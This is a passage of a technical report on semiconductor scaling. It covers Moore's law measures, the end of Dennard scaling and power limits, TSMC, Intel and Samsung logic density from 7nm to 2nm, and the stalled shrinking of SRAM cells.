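| Transistors per die | Yes, for the cheapest size of chip in 1965 and the most complex chips in 1975 | Doubles every two years | Fails: 3.7 years from 2020, 3.0 from 2017 |
| Transistors per package | No | Doubles every two years | Narrowly misses: 2.3 years, including the one-off gain from a second die |
| Transistor density | As a supporting figure in 1965; more important to him later | Doubles every two years for the same kind of circuit | Open: needs measurements of each process |
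| Cost per transistor | Yes | Keeps falling from node to node after yields settle | Open: needs wafer prices and yields |
| Performance per dollar | No | Doubles every two years in one number format | Passes at 16 bits on Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures (2.0 years), misses on Epoch AI's (2.6) |

### Does counting packages move the goalposts?

Adding a second die is an easy way to double the transistor count of a package. The B200 has nearly twice as much processor silicon as the H100, according to Electronic Specifier's *TechInsights releases analysis of NVIDIA Blackwell*. Nvidia has to pay for that silicon, so the second die didn't increase density or, by itself, lower the cost per transistor. In 1965 a higher count mattered because each component got cheaper. Critics are right that counting transistors per package leaves out this part of the law.

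It is also hard to decide which chips to count. A Rubin package has 336 billion transistors without its memory chips and 2.8 trillion with them, since the memory adds another 2.5 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. Nvidia has advertised six trillion for a "superchip" made of two Rubin packages and a central processor. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* questioned this figure because it would take 30 dies even at a generous 200 billion transistors each. The figure makes sense if memory is included, since the two packages then have 5.7 trillion. Nvidia claims 220 trillion for a whole rack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026). Without their memory, the rack's 72 Rubin processors account for 24 trillion, or 11 percent.

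Even Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU, or graphics processor. Lockwood records in his online notes on data-centre hardware that Nvidia planned in 2025 to count dies instead of packages from Rubin onward, so a rack with 72 packages would have been called the NVL144. Nvidia now calls the rack NVL72 again.

A reasonable rule, however, is to count all the processor dies that software can use as one processor, leave out the memory, and do the same for every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat a GPU with several dies as a single logical GPU. The two GPU dies on earlier Nvidia boards such as the K80 communicated through a relatively slow switch, while a much faster direct link joins the dies of the B200 and Rubin. The A100's 54.2 billion transistors and Rubin's 336 billion both exclude memory, so the comparison is fair and the doubling time of 2.3 years stands. It measures how much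 silicon engineers can make work together, which matters to people who train large models, but not how small or cheap transistors have become.

Keeping the transistor count per package growing at the same rate also takes more and more silicon. If the count per die keeps doubling every 3.7 years, the number of dies per package has to double every six years to maintain the 2.3-year pace, or about every 4.4 years to reach Moore's pace. Nvidia has already shown a four-die package, Rubin Ultra, so it has a plan for at least the next doubling.

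### What the 1965 paper foresaw

Defenders of package counting can cite Moore's statement that it might be "more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions", packaged separately and connected. On this reading, Moore's law included processors made of several dies from the beginning.

But Moore was discussing the cost of design. He had just asked when it would make sense to build very complex chips, and his answer was to minimise the total cost of a system, for instance by spreading the engineering over many identical items. Standard building blocks would also let a manufacturer produce a wide range of equipment quickly. Rubin's dies share one package and are each about as large as a machine can print, so they are not the smaller functions Moore meant. Nvidia added a second die because the H100's die was already close to that limit.

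The passage supports the defenders better as an economic argument. Suppose that 60 percent of small dies work. If flaws strike independently, only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of dies twice as large will work. A wafer with room for 100 small dies then gives 30 working pairs, while the same wafer with 50 large dies gives 18 working ones. If joining the small dies costs little enough, the pairs are a cheaper way to buy the same number of transistors, and the 1965 paper is about this kind of choice.

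The paper gives good support for building a processor from two dies, but much less for adding their transistors together to check the doubling. Moore's forecast of 65,000 components was for a single silicon chip, and he never suggested counting a system of several chips towards it.

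## The end of Dennard scaling and the limit set by power

A second die adds transistors to a package, but every transistor gives off heat when it switches, and that heat has to be removed. For about thirty years this hardly restricted the number of transistors on a chip, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. Around 2005, power stopped falling in proportion to size. Transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a single processor nearly stalled. Power is therefore arguably more responsible than any later slowing in density for the end of the old rate of progress.

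### Dennard's rules

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. Divide the transistor's length, its width and the thickness of the insulation under its gate by a factor k. Divide the voltage by k too, and multiply by k the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the transistor works as it did before. The rest follows:

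- The current falls by a factor of k, and so does the capacitance.
- The delay, which is capacitance times voltage divided by current, also falls by k, so the transistor switches k times as fast.
- The power, which is voltage times current, falls by k².
- The number of transistors in a given area rises by k², so power per unit of area stays constant.

The switching power of a whole chip gives the same answer. With N transistors per unit of area, capacitance C, voltage V and clock frequency f, power per unit of area is proportional to

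N · C · V² · f

Under Dennard's rules, the switching power of a chip of fixed area is multiplied by k² · (1/k) · (1/k²) · k, which equals 1. These factors are the changes in the number of transistors, the capacitance of each, the square of the voltage, and the frequency. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k for one generation. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip, they run 1.4 times as fast, and each switch takes 36 percent as much energy.

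Chip makers followed these rules only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* shows that processors ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. The industry had just moved to CMOS circuits, which draw current almost only while their output changes. This saved so much power that nobody needed to lower the voltage. After the mid-1990s, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130nm node.

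Power per unit of area still rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, mainly because designers doubled the clock frequency with each generation. Faster transistors alone would have raised the frequency by a factor of about 1.4. Designers got the rest from better circuits and from deeper pipelines, which split the work on each instruction into more, shorter stages.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

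A transistor leaks current even when it is off, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the channel. Lowering the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, increases this leakage exponentially. At room temperature, even an ideal conventional transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. An example from Horowitz and colleagues implies a tenfold increase about every 80 millivolts. This interval depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it.

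Dennard's rules divide the threshold voltage by 1.4 each generation, so a threshold of 350 millivolts falls to 250 millivolts. If leakage rises tenfold for every 80-millivolt drop in threshold, this reduction raises it about 18-fold. The next generation lowers the threshold to 179 millivolts and multiplies leakage by almost another eight.

Designers could ignore leakage while it was a tiny part of a chip's total power. Once it became significant, they had to choose a threshold voltage that balanced leakage against speed. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a chip uses the least total power when leakage is about 30 percent of its active power.

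Once the threshold voltage stopped falling, the supply voltage could not fall much further, because transistors slow down as the supply approaches the threshold. Circuits can run below the threshold, but they are then 100 to 1,000 times slower than an efficient low-voltage design and save only half the energy per operation.

If voltage had kept falling at the old rate, a 22nm chip would have run at 0.22 volts, about the same as the threshold voltage. Horowitz (2014) concluded from limited data that supply voltages at peak performance had stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 volts. Fin-shaped transistors, which leak less, then allowed a cut of 100 to 200 millivolts. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) contrasts a tenfold rise in transistor counts over the previous decade with a 30 percent drop in voltage. Under Dennard's rules, voltage should have fallen by 68 percent with ten times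 as many transistors in the same area.

### Flat clocks and more cores

Suppose each generation shrinks a transistor's dimensions by a factor k of 1.4, but voltage and clock speed stay the same. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each uses about 0.7 times as much energy per switch because its capacitance is smaller. The area therefore gives off 1.4 times as much heat after one generation and 3.8 times as much after four.

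Horowitz and colleagues saw three ways to make up the missing factor of 1.4. Designers could still lower the voltage a little with each generation, let the average transistor switch less often, or make smaller chips.

Chipmakers could no longer keep raising clock speeds because processors had reached about 130 watts, which the National Research Council called the physical limit of air cooling. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that clock speeds reached 3 to 4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and have not improved in nearly two decades. The speed at which one processor runs a single sequence of instructions rose almost a thousandfold from the late 1980s to 2010 and has been essentially flat since.

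Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, at a lower voltage. If the voltage can drop from 1 volt to 0.8, each operation takes 0.8², or 64 percent, of the energy. In Horowitz and colleagues' figures for a simple 90nm circuit, a small gain in speed takes about ten times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.7.

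Programs also have to be able to use the cores. If a share s of a program's work has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the speedup from n cores as

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

In lecture slides, Hennessy (2020) dates the multicore era from 2005 to 2017 and names Amdahl's law and the end of Dennard scaling as obstacles to its continuing. Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 1 percent sequential runs 39 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, and a program that is 10 percent sequential runs less than 9 times as fast.

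### Dark silicon

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) forecast its extent at each node from 45nm to 8nm. They took future clock speeds, voltages and capacitances from the industry's roadmap, then repeated the forecast with more conservative figures. They used data on real processors to find the least area and power a core needs to reach a given speed, then estimated how fast twelve parallel programs would run on various arrangements of such cores.

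The model limited every future chip to 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, the same as four Intel cores made at 45nm, not counting the larger caches. It added cores until it ran out of area or power, or until more cores no longer helped enough. It counted any remaining area as dark.

Under the roadmap's figures, 21 percent of the core area would be dark at 22nm and more than half at 8nm. By 2024, the programs would run 7.9 times as fast on average, compared with 32 times if performance doubled in each of five generations. Under the conservative figures, they would run only 3.7 times as fast.

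Heat was only part of the reason chip area went dark. Even with practically unlimited power, eight of the twelve programs ran no more than ten times as fast, because they couldn't keep more cores busy. The model counted area that couldn't be usefully filled as dark. For ray tracing, a graphics task that splits up easily, the researchers got 4,864 cores at 8nm with only 8 percent of the area dark.

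The roadmap's projected clock speeds were far too high. They implied that a core running at 3 gigahertz at 45nm would run at almost 12 gigahertz at 8nm. The conservative version predicted a gain of about a third, which was much closer to what happened. But the forecast also assumed a fixed power budget and general-purpose work, and neither assumption held for AI chips.

### Why AI chips cope better

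The matrix multiplication in AI work is more like ray tracing than like most of the twelve programs, so a designer can keep thousands of arithmetic units busy and run them at modest speed. Horowitz and colleagues recommended extra parallel units for this kind of work, and suggested that a future chip might combine a conventional processor with an array of parallel ones. Specialised units also save energy because they avoid much of the overhead of general-purpose hardware.

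AI chips also use more power. Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 700 watts, more than five times the supposed air-cooling limit of 130 watts. Manufacturers sell air-cooled H100 servers, so 130 watts was evidently a practical limit for the computers of the time and not a physical one.

The H100 doesn't use especially much power for its size, however. Its 700 watts average 0.86 watts per square millimetre over its 814-square-millimetre die, and some of that power goes to the memory chips in the package. The four Intel cores in the dark-silicon study used 1.13 watts per square millimetre. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because cores are the hottest part of a processor and the H100 figure is an average over the whole die. But they suggest that the H100 needs so much power mainly because it is so large.

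Rubin, which has two dies and 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, should need far more power. If each transistor needs 30 percent less power at the same speed, in line with Zhang's figure for the step from 5nm to 3nm, the package needs 4.2 × 0.7, or about 2.9, times the H100's 700 watts, for a total of about 2,000 watts. This is a rough estimate, not Nvidia's specification, and it assumes that the memory's power grows in proportion to the rest and that Rubin runs at the H100's clock speed. On the same assumptions, a Rubin package limited to 700 watts could run only about a third of its transistors at once.

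At 2,000 watts each, the 72 packages in a rack would give off 144 kilowatts of heat. Nvidia cools these racks with liquid. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as a litre of air. Liquid cooling lets makers put more power into each package, but it doesn't reduce the electricity the transistors need, which the data centre still has to supply and pay for.

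### The present pace, and whether power is to blame

TSMC states a power saving of roughly 30 percent for A14 over N2, the same as Zhang's figure per step, and a 20 percent rise in logic density, according to Engadget's *TSMC shows off 1.4nm chip tech that will appear in future iPhones*. Engadget calls the gains from N3 to N2 similar. Because the second saving applies to the power left after the first, the two steps together reduce power to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of the N3 level, a saving of 51 percent. The article instead adds the two savings and concludes that A14 chips could be 60 percent more efficient than 3nm ones. Foundries also normally quote a node's power saving and its speed gain as alternatives, so a designer can't get both in full.

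| Change in one generation | Dennard's rules, k = 1.4 | Constant voltage and clock, k = 1.4 | N2 to A14, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 0.84 |

Three savings of 30 percent between 2020 and 2028 would make transistors 2.9 times as efficient, a doubling about every five years. Katti and colleagues put the historical rate for computing as a whole at a doubling every 1.57 years, or a 34-fold gain in eight years. They add that this trend is flattening as chips approach the minimum energy per operation.

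Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. By Katti and colleagues' figures, the largest counts rose from well over 100 million in the mid-2000s to more than 10 billion in 2020. That is up to a hundredfold rise, or a doubling about every two and a half years. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for the transistor count alone, when it argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt.

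Clock speeds were flat throughout those years, so slower growth in density can't have stalled them. Power explains much of the stall but not all of it. Clock speed had earlier doubled with each generation, and up to a factor of 1.4 of that doubling came from better circuits and shorter pipeline stages. Designers can shorten a stage only so far. The National Research Council likewise blamed power only "partially" for the slowdown.

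Since about 2020, power has been a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Under Dennard's rules, a shrink that raises density by 20 percent would cut the energy per switch by about 24 percent. TSMC claims a cut of 30 percent. If its figures hold up in real products, its new nodes do slightly better than Dennard scaling for the density gained, and the heat from a square millimetre should fall with each node at a given clock speed. Each node now adds too few transistors to sustain the old pace, even when a chip can run all of them. Makers of AI chips have compensated by adding whole dies, each of which adds its full share of heat.

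## Measured transistor density from 7nm to 2nm

TSMC's densest logic cells held about 91 million transistors per square millimetre at N7 in 2018. Estimates for N2, which entered production in 2025, range from 236 to 313 million. These estimates imply that density has doubled about every four to five years since N7. Most of the gap between the estimates comes from different ways of calculating density. Real chips are usually less dense than the densest cells their process offers.

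### From two lengths to a density

Chip designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows. All the cells in a row have the same height, and their widths are multiples of the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Cell height and gate pitch therefore set the area of every cell.

Intel wanted every manufacturer to calculate density from the same two cells. Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, chose a NAND gate, a simple circuit of four transistors, and a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and helps engineers test the chip. The formula is

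density = 0.6 · (transistors in the NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 · (transistors in the flip-flop / its area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in typical designs. Bohr rejected the average density of whole chips as a measure, which also depends on chip design, and wanted chipmakers to report the size of their memory cells separately.

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* applies the formula to N5. It measured a cell height of 210 nanometres and a gate pitch of 51 nanometres from electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip, so a strip of the row one gate pitch wide covers 210 × 51 = 10,710 square nanometres.

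- The NAND gate is three pitches wide. Four transistors in 32,130 square nanometres make 124.5 MTr/mm².
- The flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 pitches wide. It covers 203,490 square nanometres, which makes 157.3 MTr/mm².
- The weighted sum is 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3, or 137.6 MTr/mm².

For cells of these widths, the formula reduces to about 1.474 million divided by the product of cell height and pitch in nanometres. N7 has a height of 240 and a pitch of 57, but each of its cells is one pitch wider, which lowers its density to 90.6 million transistors per square millimetre.

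Intel had something to gain from the formula, which it promoted alongside its own 10nm process. By Intel's count, that process scored 100.8, beating N7. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* said Bohr had supposedly revived an old metric that the site had never heard of, but still found it useful because it captures improvements in cell design that the pitches alone miss. The result is also easy to check, and Angstronomics got 100.3 for the same Intel process.

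### How cells shrink when pitches barely do

Density by this formula rose 52 percent from N7 to N5. The tighter gate pitch accounts for a factor of 1.12 and the shorter cell for 1.14. The remaining factor of 1.19 came from reducing the barrier between neighbouring cells from two dummy gates to one. Dummy gates take up space but switch nothing.

Intel had made the same change at 10nm, for a gain of about 20 percent, according to SemiWiki. TSMC later used a single barrier in N6, a refined version of N7. With N7's height and pitch and the narrower cells, the formula gives 107.7 MTr/mm². Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* cites the same density for N6 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

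Engineers call this kind of work design-technology co-optimisation, in which process developers and cell designers change the process and the cells together to save area. Most of the other methods make the cell shorter.

- **Fewer fins.** In the generations before gate-all-around, the current runs through upright fins of silicon. N7's fast cells have three fins per transistor and are 300 nanometres high, while its dense cells have two and are 240 high. A transistor with fewer fins carries less current, so designers pay for the saving in speed. N3E offers alternating rows of two-fin and one-fin cells, and designers can put the transistors that need more current in the larger rows.
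- **Contacts over the gate.** The wire that controls a transistor used to meet the gate beside the channel, to avoid touching the source or drain. Putting that contact directly above the channel frees the space beside it.
- **Narrower gaps.** Each cell holds two complementary types of transistor with a gap between them. Intel narrowed this gap in its Intel 4 process, whose three-fin cells reach 122.8 MTr/mm² against 92.3 for N5's three-fin cells, even though Intel's wires are further apart.
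- **Power from the back.** Intel's 18A supplies power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel says this raises density by roughly 10 percent.

These methods have made the pitches a poor guide to density. The newest process from the Chinese foundry SMIC has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres, which is tighter than the 36 nanometres in Intel's first 18A product. Yet SemiAnalysis found the SMIC process 38 percent less dense than 18A's densest cells.

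Cell height can also shrink less than wire spacing. N5's tightest wires are 30 percent closer together than N7's, but its dense cells are only 12.5 percent shorter. TSMC used part of the saved space to run five signal wires across each cell, up from four in N7. It also chose a type of barrier that needs extra connections under the power wires, which added to the cells' height.

Most of these steps work only once. A cell can go from two dummy gates to one, but it still needs a barrier, and no transistor can have less than one fin. Angstronomics considers the lowest layers of wiring the largest obstacle to shorter cells. Every transistor has to connect to them, and making the wires much thinner and closer together raises their resistance and capacitance too much.

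### What TSMC's percentages refer to

TSMC claimed that N5 had about 1.8 times the logic density of N7, far more than the 1.52 times given by the formula. Analysts and journalists multiplied N7's density by the claimed ratio and got 171 MTr/mm², a figure that circulated for years.

The first chip made on N5 was Apple's A14, with 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimetres, or 134 MTr/mm². SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* took 171 MTr/mm² as the theoretical density and calculated that the A14 had reached only 78 percent of it, whereas Apple's earlier chips had reached more than 90 percent of theirs. Angstronomics has a better explanation, which is that N5's density was only 137.6 MTr/mm², so the A14 reached 97 percent of it. No other N5 chip that Angstronomics looked at reached 171 either.

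TSMC instead compared the area of a complete processor core, an Arm Cortex-A72, laid out in each process. Engineers can lay out the same core to be larger and faster or smaller and slower, so the ratio depends on which two layouts they compare. One argument for this method is that it includes wiring savings that the formula leaves out. For N5, however, the density of finished chips followed the formula rather than TSMC's claim.

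For recent nodes, TSMC also quotes a chip density that assumes a mix of circuits. For N3E, the mix was 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits, which handle jobs such as external connections. Logic shrinks much faster than the other two. Angstronomics used TSMC's comparison of processor cores to estimate N3E's densest logic at 215 MTr/mm², 56 percent above N5. If logic takes up half a chip and nothing else on it shrinks, the chip shrinks to 0.5/1.56 + 0.5, or 82 percent, of its old area, and its average density rises by only 22 percent.

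That is close to the 20 percent per step Zhang gave for TSMC's recent nodes. Gains of 56 percent and 20 percent can therefore both fairly describe the same process.

TSMC first promised that N2 would have a chip density more than 10 percent above that of its 3nm process, and later promised about 15 percent. For A14, it promises a gain of just over 20 percent, but only for logic. If logic fills half of a chip and the other circuits stay the same size, that gain would raise the chip's average density by only 9 percent. The larger figure for A14 is therefore not evidence that progress is speeding up again.

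### Two sets of figures for 2nm

TechInsights puts the densest cells of TSMC's N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²), those of Intel's 18A at 238 and those of Samsung's SF2 at 231, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. In *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025), TrendForce relayed a leak that gave much lower figures for N2 (236) and 18A (184), and 237 for a planned process from the Japanese firm Rapidus.

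The leaked density figures appear to have been calculated directly with Bohr's formula. For Rapidus, applying the formula to the leaked cell height of 138 and gate pitch of 45 gives 237.3, which matches the leaked density. This confirms the arithmetic, but not the dimensions.

In *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, Nenni asked readers of an industry forum how accurate the leaked figures were. One reader found TSMC's figures suspicious because they put N2 at only 3 percent denser than N3, when TSMC had promised more than 10 percent. The leaked N2 figure is 10 percent higher than Angstronomics' figure for N3E. That gain still seems low, because logic density usually increases more than the average density of a chip that mixes logic with other circuits.

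TechInsights' figures have a different weakness because they rely on the makers' improvement claims for TSMC and Samsung, and on its analysts' own pitch estimates for Intel, as SemiWiki explains. Dividing TechInsights' N2 figure of 313 by TSMC's claimed improvement of 1.15 times gives 272 for the 3nm generation, already 27 percent above Angstronomics' estimate. Most of the disagreement therefore probably dates from before N2. The industry also got the wrong figure for N5 by multiplying an old density by a maker's claim.

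A later teardown supports the lower number for 18A. SemiAnalysis measured SMIC's process at 113.4 MTr/mm² and placed it 38 percent below 18A, which implies about 183 MTr/mm² for 18A, nearly the same as the leaked figure and far below TechInsights' 238. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* repeats the TechInsights figures but warns that they depend heavily on the assumed mix of cells.

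The lower set is therefore safer to use, though the N2 figure may be somewhat too low. The doubling times below compare each process with the one above it from the same maker.

| Process | Volume production | Maker's claim | Densest cells by Bohr's formula (MTr/mm²) | TechInsights' estimate (MTr/mm²) | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | – | 90.6 | – | – |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 1.7 to 1.84 × N7 (logic) | 137.6 | – | 3.3 years |
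| TSMC N3E | 2023 | about 1.6 × N5 (logic) | 215 | – | 4.7 years |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | about 1.15 × N3E (mixed chip) | 236 | 313 | 15 years; 10 on TSMC's claim |
| Samsung 4LPE | 2021 | – | 136.5 | – | – |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | – | – | 231 | 5.3 years, across two methods |
| Intel 10nm | 2019 | 100.8 MTr/mm² | 100.3 | – | – |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | about 10% from backside power alone | about 184 | 238 | 6.9 years; 4.8 on TechInsights' figure |

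None of the makers is close to doubling its density every two years. Even if N2 reaches 313 million transistors per square millimeter, TSMC's density has grown since N5 at a rate that would double it about every 4.2 years. Samsung's figure is probably too favorable, because TechInsights' estimates are higher than the formula's for both of the other makers.

### Chips in the shops

A phone chip's average density can change even when the process does not, as with Nvidia's dies. Apple's A15 has 15 billion transistors on 107.7 square millimetres, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple A15 Die Shot and Annotation*. That is 139 MTr/mm², about 4 percent denser than the A14, although SemiAnalysis found that the process density had not changed. The A15 is also slightly above the formula's 137.6 MTr/mm², which is possible because memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does.

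By one count in late 2025, the densest chips on sale were only about 35 percent denser than Apple's M1, a laptop chip made on N5 in 2020. At that rate, density takes between eleven and twelve years to double. If the M1 was about as dense as the A14, made on the same process in the same year, the densest chips in late 2025 had about 181 MTr/mm². The densest logic cells became 56 percent denser between N5 and N3E, so finished chips gained less than the best logic did.

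Chips from the 2nm generation have since gone on sale. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* notes that Intel's Panther Lake uses 18A and Samsung's Exynos 2600 uses SF2. Apple announced the M6, its first 2nm chip, on 25 August 2026, and Liu (2026), in *Apple's M6 marks a transitional step before wider 2nm adoption*, confirms that TSMC makes it. Apple (2026) says the M6 has "greater transistor density" and a smaller die, but gives neither a transistor count nor a die area.

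The A20 Pro, the phone chip Apple introduced in September, is harder to place because Apple did not name its exact process. MacTech's *Apple's A20 Pro is rumored to use TSMC's base N2 process* (2026) reports the long-standing rumour that the chip uses the basic version of N2, while Qualcomm and MediaTek are expected to use the improved N2P. *Apple A20 Pro* (Schilling, 2026) found that Apple has fitted more into a die the same size as the A19 Pro's, which Notebookcheck lists as 98.6 square millimetres.

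Die size alone is weak evidence about density. Notebookcheck reports that the A19 Pro is 6 percent smaller than its 105-square-millimetre predecessor and credits the N3P process for most of the reduction. Wccftech's *Apple Made A19 Pro 10% Smaller Than A18 Pro* puts the drop at 10 percent and says that N3P saves only 4 percent of area, crediting Apple's designers for the rest. Measurements from Apple's own chip images are also unreliable. SemiAnalysis' *Apple M2 Die Shot and Architecture Analysis* concluded that Apple had probably altered its image of the M2, because circuits that should have matched those on the M1 were too small in it.

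There is no reliable measured density for an N2 product yet. If the new chips gain the full 15 percent that TSMC promised, the densest will reach about 208 MTr/mm², about 55 percent more than the M1 six years earlier. That would be a doubling time of about nine and a half years. A transistor count and a measured die area for the M6 or A20 Pro would replace this estimate.

Transistor density has risen more in AI chips than in phone and laptop chips because AI chips started further below the density of the densest available cells. Nvidia's H100 averages 98 MTr/mm², which is close to the 92.3 of N5's high-performance cells but only 71 percent of the density of N5's densest cells. Rubin averages at least 196, about 91 percent of Angstronomics' figure for N3E. Nvidia's density at least doubled between the two chips, while the densest available logic improved by 56 percent. The rest of the gain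 must have come from the choice and mix of circuits, and Nvidia can't repeat much of it if Rubin is already so close to the limit.

### A pause or a lasting slowdown

The small density gain at N2 may be temporary. N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors, and Angstronomics expected a cautious design that aimed for lower power and higher speed instead of density. It cited the precedent of TSMC's 16nm process, which introduced fin-shaped transistors and also brought little gain in density. Shipped chips have also often been below the long-run trend shortly before a major new node. If the gain is small for these reasons, TSMC has changed the transistor first and will shrink it later, with help from backside power, which it plans to introduce in A16.

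TSMC's plans for A14 suggest that the slowdown at N2 was more than a pause. A14 will be the company's second generation of gate-all-around transistors, so it has had time to learn from N2, but it promises only about 20 percent more density three years later. At that rate, density takes about eleven years to double. Between N5 and N3E, TSMC raised density by 56 percent in the same length of time.

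From N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028, the density of the densest cells would rise from 90.6 to between 280 and 300 MTr/mm², depending on whether the leaked figure or TSMC's claim is used for N2. That is slightly more than a threefold increase in ten years, compared with 32-fold if density doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

On TSMC's own schedule, the slowdown has therefore lasted too long to be explained by a single cautious node. But it covers only two steps, both around the same change of transistor, so a larger gain after 2028 is still possible. Logic density will not double every two years this decade, as Moore's law would require, unless TSMC is greatly understating A14's density gain.

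## Why on-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

Logic still gets denser at each node, but the memory beside it has hardly shrunk since 2020. TSMC's densest memory cell covers 0.021 square micrometres at both N5 and N2, which is two full nodes later. In that time, engineers have fitted about 19 percent more memory into a square millimetre, mainly by cutting down the circuits around the cells. AI chips depend on this memory to keep numbers close to the arithmetic units that use them.

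### Six transistors with conflicting jobs

The memory on a processor die is almost all SRAM (static random-access memory). A computer's main memory is DRAM, which usually sits on separate chips. DRAM stores more bits in the same area but is about ten times slower, according to TSMC's *Memory*.

An SRAM bit cell usually has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair keeps one side high and the other low for as long as it has power. The other two are access transistors, which connect the two sides of the cell to a pair of wires called bit lines. Each column of cells shares one pair of bit lines.

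To read a cell, the memory charges both bit lines to a high voltage and turns on the access transistors. The low side of the cell drains its bit line, and an amplifier at the end of the column detects which line has dropped. But the same current pushes up the voltage on the low side of the cell. If the access transistor is too strong compared with the transistor holding that side low, the cell flips and loses its bit.

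To write a bit, the memory forces one bit line low, and the access transistor has to overpower the transistor that holds its side of the cell high. A stronger access transistor makes writing easier but reading less safe. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, Daryl Seitzer of Synopsys, which sells ready-made memory designs, calls this conflict an inherent flaw of the cell.

Designers could ease the conflict between reading and writing by making some transistors larger, but that takes area. The densest fin-based cells have only one fin per transistor, so their transistors can't get narrower. Fins also come in whole numbers, which makes it hard to tune the balance.

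Random variation makes the problem worse. Threshold voltage varies more from one transistor to the next as transistors get smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their area, so halving the area widens the spread by about 41 percent. In logic, fast transistors along a path can make up for a slow one, but each memory cell has to work by itself. A 50 MB cache, a store of recently used data, has about 419 million cells. If one in a million fails, the cache has about 420 bad bits. To expect fewer than one, the designer needs a safety margin of nearly six standard deviations. Spare rows and error correction relax this requirement, but they take up space too.

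A lower supply voltage narrows the margin further, so memory often determines the lowest voltage at which a chip can run. To keep small cells reliable, chipmakers can add assist circuits, which briefly raise or lower certain voltages during a read or write, or give the cells a separate, higher supply voltage. Both methods require extra area or power.

Memory cells also had less wasted space to remove. A cell with six transistors in 0.021 square micrometres has a density of 286 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about twice the density of N5's densest logic, and still more than the 236 million estimated for N2's.

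### Cells and arrays

Chipmakers quote memory density for a complete array, which includes the amplifiers, the write circuits and the circuits that select a row as well as the cells, so two processes with identical cells can have different quoted densities.

| Process | Densest cell (µm²) | Array density (Mb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 0.021 | 32 |
| TSMC N3B | 0.0199 | 33.6 (estimate) |
| TSMC N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 (estimate) |
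| TSMC N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 |
| Intel 4 | 0.024 | 27.8 (estimate) |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 | 38.1 |

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) estimates that N3B, the first version of N3, had a memory cell only 5 percent smaller than N5's, and that the cell in N3E, the relaxed version meant for most products, was the same size as N5's.

WikiChip Fuse illustrated the change with an imaginary chip of ten billion transistors, 40 percent of them in memory. Moving it from TSMC's 16nm process to N5 would shrink the memory 3.6-fold, from 45 to 12.6 square millimetres, and the logic about 4.8-fold. Memory was already lagging behind logic, but it was still shrinking a lot. Moving from N5 to N3E would shrink the logic by more than a quarter and the memory not at all, raising the memory's share of the die from 22.5 percent to nearly 30.

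The estimates for 3nm may be a little low. TSMC says N2's array density is 1.1 times that of the previous node, which implies about 35 Mb/mm² for 3nm.

### How 2nm gained density without a smaller cell

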